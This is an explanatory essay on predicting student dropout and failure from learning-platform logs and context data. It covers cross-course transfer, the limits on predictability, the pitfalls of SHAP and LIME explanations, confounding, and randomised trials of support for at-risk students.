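The same click can mean different things in different courses, because teachers decide which tools to use, what earns marks and what is compulsory. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 study in which Conijn and colleagues compared 17 courses at one institution. No single set of log variables predicted results consistently, and models transferred poorly from course to course.

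Schwerter and colleagues ran a newer test with 389 students in three computer science courses at two German universities in the winter of 2023–24. All the students used the same exercise software. The researchers predicted who would get a grade of 3.7 or worse, which is a fail or close to one, and then applied models from one course to another. A random forest was the most accurate within a course, but a simpler regression that shrinks its weights towards zero transferred better. Accuracy and calibration both fell when a model from one university was applied at the other.

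Two of the courses taught logic, one at each university. In the first, 56% of the participants were at risk, and in the second only 14%. A rough calculation shows what that does to a score. Suppose that weak and strong students differ in their behaviour in the same way in both courses. The odds of being at risk then need rescaling by the ratio of the two base rates:

odds in course 2 = odds in course 1 × (0.14 / 0.86) / (0.56 / 0.44) ≈ odds in course 1 × 0.13

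A student with a predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. In the second course, the same behaviour corresponds to odds of about 1 to 2, or a risk of 34%. This correction requires the second course's base rate, which nobody knows before the exam, so Schwerter and colleagues treat results that use it as an optimistic upper bound.

The assumption is doubtful. At the first university, exercises earned bonus points for the exam. At the second, students needed a minimum number of points to take the exam, so they did the exercises partly to meet that requirement. The requirement may also explain some of the lower base rate, since the weakest students may not have qualified for the exam. The second university hosted its slides and forum on another site, so the researchers had no click data for either.

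The Open University trains a separate model on each module's previous run, which avoids most of this problem but doesn't account for changes within a module. One interviewed student emailed her tutor for help before a planned strike in December 2019 and got no reply. The researchers wonder whether the strike was the reason.

It is hard to judge from public data how far findings about activity logs hold elsewhere. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 74 studies that predicted student outcomes. The review mentions only three that used public datasets, and all three used the Open University dataset.

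### What happens when researchers add context

If missing circumstances cause many errors, adding them should improve the predictions. The results so far are mixed.

*Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* began with a survey asking students what affected their results. More than three quarters of the 29 respondents named time management, motivation and the lack of a computer. The researchers then added groups of variables one after another to a model of 284 students at a university in sub-Saharan Africa.

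| Variables in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Early quiz and test marks | 0.724 |
| + gender, sponsorship, COVID-19 cohort, platform activity | 0.740 |
| + course load and subject | 0.724 |
| + computer ownership, training and experience | 0.715 |
| + students' written reasons for choosing their subjects | 0.716 |
| + interactions between all of these | 0.681 |

The survey answers made the model slightly worse. But with 98 failing students, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.03, so only the last drop is large enough to take seriously. The survey did not ask about paid work, debt or caring responsibilities. The closest variable to a financial one was sponsorship, which was in the group of variables that improved the model. Students who paid their own fees were at higher risk.

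Predictions from a much richer survey were no better. In *Machine learning predicts upper secondary education dropout*, Psyridou, Prezja and colleagues (2024) used data from a Finnish study that followed about 2,000 children from kindergarten. Its 311 variables covered parents' education, burnout, bullying, smoking, motivation and relationships with teachers, as well as reading and arithmetic. The best model's AUC for predicting who would not finish upper secondary school on time was 0.61 using data up to age 13 and 0.65 using data up to age 16.

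Finnish official records gave better results. *Predictors of non-completion of upper secondary education in Finland* reports an AUC of 0.814 from seven variables, about the same as from the full set. The strongest predictors were unauthorised absences and placement in care outside the family home, followed by school grades, a diagnosis of anxiety or depression, visits to a family counselling centre and family poverty.

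The two Finnish results come from different samples and are not directly comparable, but the contrast makes sense. An official record of a child entering care marks a serious event, and such records cover every child. Questionnaire data are incomplete, and the answers do not clearly separate mild from serious trouble. Psyridou and colleagues started with 586 variables and had to drop every one with more than 30% of its values missing.

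Students' comments are another source of missing context. *SentiDrop* (2025) combines the sentiment of distance learners' comments with background and activity data, and reports that the combined model predicts better than existing models. That comparison alone does not show how much the comments contributed, and students who have disengaged may not comment at all.

None of these studies measures how much adding hours of paid work, debt or caring responsibilities improves a model that already uses grades and logs. The Open University's loan data would have allowed this test, and a published comparison of predictions before and after adding such data would be more useful than another survey of motivation.

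### How predictable a student's life is

There may be a limit to how accurate predictions can be, no matter how much context is added. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a study of American children born around 2000, in which researchers interviewed the families six times over 15 years. Research teams competed to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and material hardship. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they submitted 160 models, and all performed poorly.

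Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, give details for grades. The teams had 12,942 variables from birth to age nine and 2,121 children to learn from, and the best model explained 19% of the variation. To find out why, the researchers split the average squared error into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

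*Y* is the outcome, *X* is all the data the model has about a person, and *f*(*X*) is its prediction. Var(*Y* | *X*) is the variation in outcomes among people whose data are identical. Lundberg and colleagues call the average of this variation "irreducible error" because no algorithm can remove it without different data. The last term, learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for people with the same data.

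Adding variables can lower irreducible error but raise learning error. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a model trained on 284 computing students has too few examples of most of them. This is probably why the survey data did not help for these students. More students would reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades the best model had badly mispredicted. They found three sources of irreducible error:

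- **Later events.** Charles, whose predicted grade average was 3.15 out of 4, got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and played video games there.
- **Things nobody measured.** Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 against 3.04. An elderly neighbour looked after her before school, and her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better one.
- **Coarse measurement.** Hennessey chose the lowest option, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother. They physically fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out. She got 1.25 against a predicted 2.71.

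The Open University errors fit the same scheme. Illness in the last fortnight is a later event, and a broken computer or a delayed loan may be too. The researchers suspect that a specific mental health category would have raised the predicted risk for three interviewed students, so disability may have been measured too coarsely. However, the families' interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions much, while the Open University researchers found one candidate, loan status.

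In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same families. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median model explained 3% of the variation, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A regression on the single best variable did almost as well, with a median difference of one percentage point.

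These results suggest that a school's predictions of who will struggle at 15, made from a nine-year-old's record, are likely to be poor. They are weaker evidence about an adviser's predictions for the next two weeks. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions where the horizon is very short or where a past value of the outcome predicts the next one. Many student risk models meet one or both conditions. The Open University's model, which predicted an event two weeks away, had an AUC of 0.89 across all 50,442 predictions.

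Cantrell and colleagues also mention an exception. Sivak and colleagues found that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large official registers did, mainly because it recorded whether people intended to have children. A college might likewise learn more by asking students whether they plan to return, or whether their fees are covered, than by asking how motivated they are.

A low ceiling on accuracy does not make a circumstance unimportant. In the earlier example of 1,000 students with identical logs, long working hours tripled the risk of dropping out, from 10% to 30%. Recording those hours perfectly would still explain only about 6.5% of the variation in who drops out:

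0.42 × 0.58 × 0.2² / (0.184 × 0.816) ≈ 0.065

Here 0.42 is the share of students who work long hours, 0.2 is the difference in risk and 0.184 is the overall dropout rate. The model is poor by the standards of the Challenge, but at a threshold of 20% it flagged 126 of the 184 future dropouts, while the blind model flagged none, so explained variation is a poor guide to how many students advisers could reach.

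### What collecting context costs students

The Open University's false alarms came largely from students who preferred print, already knew the subject or caught up late. Questions about these circumstances are easy to answer and reveal little private information. The students the model missed had money trouble, family duties and illness, which are hard to talk about, and it would be harder to correct the university's misuse of this information. Asking only the less sensitive questions would therefore mainly save tutors' time. To find students who go without help, the university would have to ask about the more sensitive problems.

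Records pose the same problem. The Finnish model did well partly by using psychiatric diagnoses and placement in care. If a university used such data, a tutor who saw a high score beside good marks might guess at an illness the student had chosen not to mention. Using data the institution already holds avoids a new questionnaire, but a student who applies for a loan has not agreed to let the application change her risk score. Loan status still seems a reasonable place to start, because it is specific, the university already acts on it when it removes unfunded students, and it suggests what help to offer.

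*Data-driven system to predict academic grades and dropout* uses course grades in its model and notes that other personal data can help predict dropout but may take a lot of effort to gather. Even people who have agreed to take part leave some questions unanswered, as the Finnish data show.

Hlosta and colleagues doubt that an institution can capture such problems automatically in time. They want it to rely on teachers who contact students early, under a university-wide policy. This approach intrudes less on students' privacy, but it depends on tutors who reply and students willing to talk. One interviewed student avoided contacting the tutor partly out of pride, and the first 12 students had had little contact with their tutors.

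The university's own rules caused part of the missing context. It removed one student at the registration deadline, when their funding was five days from confirmation. Another student postponed the module because their money seemed unlikely to arrive before the same deadline. A longer grace period for students with pending loan applications would have helped both without requiring a risk score.

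## What a log-based model can and cannot explain

An adviser who opens a flagged student's record wants to know why she is at risk, but software can usually explain only how the recorded variables produced her score. In *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Cohausz uses "explainability" for knowing which variables mattered to a model's decision and "interpretability" for understanding how and why they matter in the world. Cohausz argues that current methods provide explainability, but that helping a student also requires interpretability.

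### Dividing one score among the variables

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the best-known explanation methods. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a shared profit among players. Here the players are the variables, and the profit is the gap between one student's score and the average score.

Suppose a model has only two variables, and the university's records of 1,000 past students look like this:

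| | Students | Dropouts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logins for a week, low last mark | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| No logins for a week, good last mark | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Logs in, low last mark | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Logs in, good last mark | 600 | 60 | 10% |

The average predicted risk is 18%, and the model predicts 60% for a new student with no logins and a low mark. SHAP divides the 42-point difference between the variables by adding them one at a time. Adding the missing logins first raises her predicted risk from 18% to 45%, the rate among all 200 students with no logins, and adding her mark then raises it to 60%. In the opposite order, her mark raises it from 18% to 30%, and the missing logins raise it from 30% to 60%.

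| | Credit to missing logins | Credit to low mark |
|---|---|---|
| Logins added first | 27 points | 15 points |
| Mark added first | 30 points | 12 points |
| Average | 28.5 points | 13.5 points |

A variable's credit is the average of *v*(*S* with the variable) − *v*(*S*) over all orders of adding the variables, where *S* is the set of variables already added and *v*(*S*) is the prediction that uses only the variables in *S*. SHAP software often fills in the unknown variable with values from other students, which changes the steps here but not the averages.

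In *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Saqr and López-Pernas explain a real student's predicted grade with a simpler method that considers the variables in a single order. Their model predicts final grades from activity on a learning platform. The average prediction is 68.5, and this student's is 64.9. Posting rarely in the forum lowered the prediction by 2.8 marks, posting irregularly lowered it by 2.3, and a high number of sessions raised it by 1.1. Reading the forum less than average raised it by 0.4, but that is not a reason to advise students to read less.

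The credits add up exactly to the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. For one of the 57 test students, the model predicted a grade nearly 22 marks too high, an error about six times the whole gap that the method divided up in the example.

### Three students with one record

Suppose three students all have the record in the invented example. Ana has flu, Ben is working through the printed textbook, and Chloe has decided to leave and has told nobody.

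| | Why there are no logins | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Illness | An extension, and another look in a week |
| Ben | Study from print | Help with the topic behind the low mark |
| Chloe | She has given up | A talk about changing course, taking a break or withdrawing before she owes fees |

Ana, Ben and Chloe have the same record, so the model gives all three a score of 60%. SHAP computes its explanation from the model and the record, so that is the same for all three too. If an adviser reads the explanation as advice to log in more, Ana can't follow it, Ben doesn't need it and Chloe will probably ignore it.

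The score can still be right on average. Suppose that of 100 past students with this record, 20 were ill, 30 were working from print and 50 had given up. If 50% of the first group, 10% of the second and 94% of the third left, there were 60 dropouts, as the model predicts, although none of the three groups had a risk of 60%.

*Why explainable AI may not be enough* (Saqr and López-Pernas, 2024) objects that explanations in education come from the combined data of all students, and so describe an average that misses individual differences. SHAP partly answers this objection by giving each student her own explanation, but the model it explains is still fitted to all students. *Individualized Analytics* (Saqr, Ito and López-Pernas) adds that patterns found by comparing people hold within one person only if people are alike and do not change over time. Comparing students with their own past might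 help with Ben, who has probably never logged in much, but it would not distinguish Ana from Chloe, because both suddenly stopped logging in.

Inactivity also changes meaning as students gain experience. *Post-trial review report* (Ho, Carson and colleagues, 2026) notes that Curtin University in Perth treats a lack of platform activity by week 2 as a warning sign, but that nobody has validated this for second- and third-year students, who often turn to the material later in the semester. Using their own criteria, Ho, Carson and colleagues flagged 901 of 1,800 commerce students in those years. Of the flagged students in the control group, 11% failed, compared with about 6% across the faculty. The flag carried some information, but about nine in ten of these students did not fail.

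### Why a heavy weight is not a cause

Chloe did not log in because she had decided to leave, so persuading her to log in would change the variable but not her decision. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on AI in healthcare, warns more generally against interpreting SHAP values causally.

A missing variable can also distort the weight on a recorded one. Suppose again that risk depends on a recorded variable *X* and an unrecorded circumstance *U*, so that *Y* = *a* + *bX* + *cU*. Both are now yes-or-no facts, and *b* and *c* are their true effects. If the circumstance is more common by *d* among students with *X* than among the others, a regression that has only *X* gives it a weight of

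*b* + *cd*

These invented cases show what that can do:

| Recorded variable | Its own effect, *b* | Missing circumstance and its effect, *c* | *d* | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logins for a week | +5 points | Having given up, +60 | 0.5 | +35 points |
| Goes to tutoring | −10 points | Struggling with the course, +40 | 0.5 | +10 points |
| First-generation status | 0 | Long hours of paid work, +20 | 0.3 | +6 points |

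The model's weight on missing logins is seven times their real effect. The model also links tutoring to higher risk, although tutoring lowers it, because struggling students are more likely to seek tutoring. A head of department who saw "attends tutoring" among the reasons for high risk might cut a service that works. First-generation status has no effect of its own here and gets weight only because it is correlated with working hours.

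Explanations can also mislead when all the relevant variables are recorded. Cohausz imagines a student, Bob, who is taking four courses and whom a model expects to drop one of them. The other three all add to his workload, but two also teach skills he needs. SHAP would probably list all three as harmful. Searching for the smallest change that reverses the prediction might suggest dropping one of the useful courses. The best advice is to drop the unrelated course, but to see that, the adviser needs to know how each course affects Bob.

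Cohausz tested the methods on artificial data, where she had decided what caused dropout. The data described 10,000 imaginary students using 26 variables, eight of them irrelevant. A neural network predicted the outcomes with 99.5% accuracy. Yet among the 318 students it expected to drop out, SHAP ranked seven of the eight irrelevant variables among the ten most important for at least one student. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of a student's record, did this with only one of the eight. A single artificial dataset is weak evidence that LIME is better in general, but the test shows that an accurate model can come with misleading explanations.

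### What would justify a causal statement

The most direct method is to contact students at random. If *T* is 1 for students whom staff contact and 0 for the others, the average effect of contact on students with record *x* is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y* | *T* = 1, *X* = *x*] − E[*Y* | *T* = 0, *X* = *x*]

The groups differ only by chance, so unrecorded circumstances such as illness or debt balance out on average. Athey and colleagues used this comparison to find which New York students gained most from reminders about financial aid. They got good results by assuming that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same amount. Multiplying the odds by 1.3, for example, raises a 10% chance to about 13%, a 50% chance to 57% and a 90% chance to 92%. This would explain why students with a middling chance of applying gained most.

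Calling a random half of the students who share Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's record would give one average effect for all three kinds of student. The result could justify a statement such as "calls help students with this record", but it wouldn't show why any of those students was at risk.

When a university can't randomise, a natural experiment may substitute for a randomised trial, as Wisconsin's cut-off for the high-risk label did. Natural experiments can also show the effect of a circumstance, such as a late loan. If a computer fault delayed some students' loans and not others', comparing the two groups' dropout rates would estimate the effect of the delay on dropout.

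Cohausz proposes a model with stated assumptions where neither is available. The analyst starts with the variables that SHAP or LIME picks out, then uses social science research to draw a diagram of causes, including unrecorded ones such as workload. A regression then tests whether the data fit the diagram. On the artificial data, this method recovered most of the true effects, but Cohausz already knew the right diagram.

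She also applied the method to 1,738 registrations for a computer science course at the University of Mannheim. The weight on age was positive in a simple regression and negative after she added a squared term for age and several combinations of variables. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for either sign is weak. Data can contradict a causal diagram but can't prove it, because different diagrams may fit the same data equally well.

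### Whether acting on the scores helps

In its review *Learning analytics (post-entry)*, TASO, a British charity that evaluates university programmes, finds the older evidence generally encouraging but still thin. In a randomised trial by Jayaprakash and colleagues (2014), at-risk students who received notifications earned grades 6% higher than the control group, but more of those at risk of failing withdrew. Dodge and colleagues (2015) found that emails to at-risk students made no overall difference to their results.

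TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024) describes two more recent British trials, in which Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities emailed some at-risk students and both emailed and phoned others. The call made no measurable difference to engagement, though some students valued it. Neither trial had a group that received neither an email nor a call, so they can't show whether the email helped.

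TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) covers three more trials, which used emails or app notifications to point students towards support services. It reports no measurable effect on academic engagement in any of them. The University of East Anglia compared a short email with a long one, so its trial did not test whether sending an email is better than sending none. The other two trials had control groups that received no targeted message. At the University of Staffordshire, 327 first-year students with low attendance got an app notification and 333 similar students did not. The two groups' later attendance and logins did not differ significantly. At Northumbria University, emails did not lead more students to refer themselves for support, but only about half of the at-risk students who received one opened it.

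Northumbria also tested whether analytics find the students who say they are struggling. Of 13,122 students, 3,093 had either a low score on a wellbeing survey or a predicted chance of continuing below 75%, and only 261 had both. If the two measures were unrelated, the overlap would be about 200, according to a rough calculation from the share of students each one picked out. TASO suggests that circumstances such as money trouble may lower both wellbeing and engagement. If so, a link to a wellbeing service would not address the cause.

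*What works to support students at risk of failure* (2024), from the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success (ACSES), describes a randomised trial at Curtin University in which staff contacted first-year students who had used a course's site 15 times or fewer in three weeks. Low activity predicted failure well, but contacting students did not improve their engagement, assignment submission or grades. The contact, which cost about $10 per student, led more moderate-risk students to withdraw before they owed fees. It made no difference for the students at highest risk, as Times Higher Education's *Beyond saving* (2025) also reported.

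Many student risk models would count those early withdrawals as bad outcomes, although the trial counted them as a benefit. A student like Chloe may be better off leaving in week 4 than failing in week 14, so the training label affects both which students a university flags and how it judges its support.

Pass rates did not rise significantly in Curtin's trial with second- and third-year students, which ran in the same year. Ho and colleagues blame late and unreliable data. With about 225 students in each group, the trial also had only about an even chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 11% to 6%.

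All of these trials tested fairly weak help. They give a university good reason to doubt that an automatic message will change much, but they don't show that grants or regular tutoring would fail. The 2020 trial of motivational contact with students who had a 31% to 40% chance of completing had a better result. None of these trials tested whether showing staff the reasons for a score improves outcomes. *Using Machine Learning Explainability Methods to Personalize Interventions for Students* describes a randomised trial of help chosen from model explanations, but its aim was to improve study habits in a computer-based learning environment, not to prevent dropout.

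*An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (Da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026) simulates support using the Open University data, which do not record who received help. In the simulation, students receive two weeks of support after a week of inactivity. If support cuts the weekly chance of withdrawal by 8%, the share of students still enrolled in week 18 rises by 1.1 percentage points. A cut of 20% raises it by 2.7 points and a cut of 60% by 8.7.

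The researchers chose how much to cut *h*, a student's chance of withdrawing in each week. The student's chance of staying is the product of (1 − *h*) over the weeks, so lowering *h* in any week automatically raises it. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the results as causal effects.

In another version, the researchers change the student's record to show recent activity and let the model recalculate her risk, which gives a gain of 1.2 points. This treats the model's weight on inactivity as the effect of inactivity, so Ben would appear to benefit from a login he doesn't need. They also warn that the rule may flag students who are inactive because of jobs or caring duties. A university could still use the simulation to compare rules before a trial, then replace the assumed effect with the one measured in the trial.

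ACSES (2025) has published a plan for a trial that comes closer to addressing the problem of the three students. About 650 students from disadvantaged groups at the University of Sydney and Curtin would answer weekly text messages about their wellbeing and academic difficulties, and their answers would shape the support they were offered.

### What staff can safely be told

A dashboard can show what the log recorded, how past students with similar records fared, and how the model calculated the score. Readers can easily mistake any of these for a statement about the student herself.

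| Statement the data support | Statement they do not support |
|---|---|
| "No logins since 3 March. Last mark: 35." | "Disengaged" |
| "Of 100 past students with this record, 60 left." | "She is at risk because she stopped logging in." |
| "Missing logins raised this score most." | "Logging in more would lower her risk." |
| "The log can't show whether she is ill, working offline or has given up. Ask her." | "Low motivation" |

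The 60% figure for past students reflects whatever support they received, so the risk without help may be higher. A claim such as "a call usually helps students with this record" needs evidence from a trial.

Cohausz would show students, instructors and study managers different information. She thinks students should generally not see their exact prediction, because a low one may discourage them and a high one may make them complacent. She thinks instructors should probably not learn who is likely to fail, because they might invest less in those students, but they could see which material a student needs help with. A study manager would see a flag and its explanation in order to contact the student. This division seems sensible, although in a small department the instructor may also be the adviser.

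Messages to students don't need to mention risk. ACSES (2024) offers universities an email template that introduces the sender, describes the help available and explains how to book an appointment. A university could send it to Ana, Ben and Chloe without guessing why they stopped logging in.
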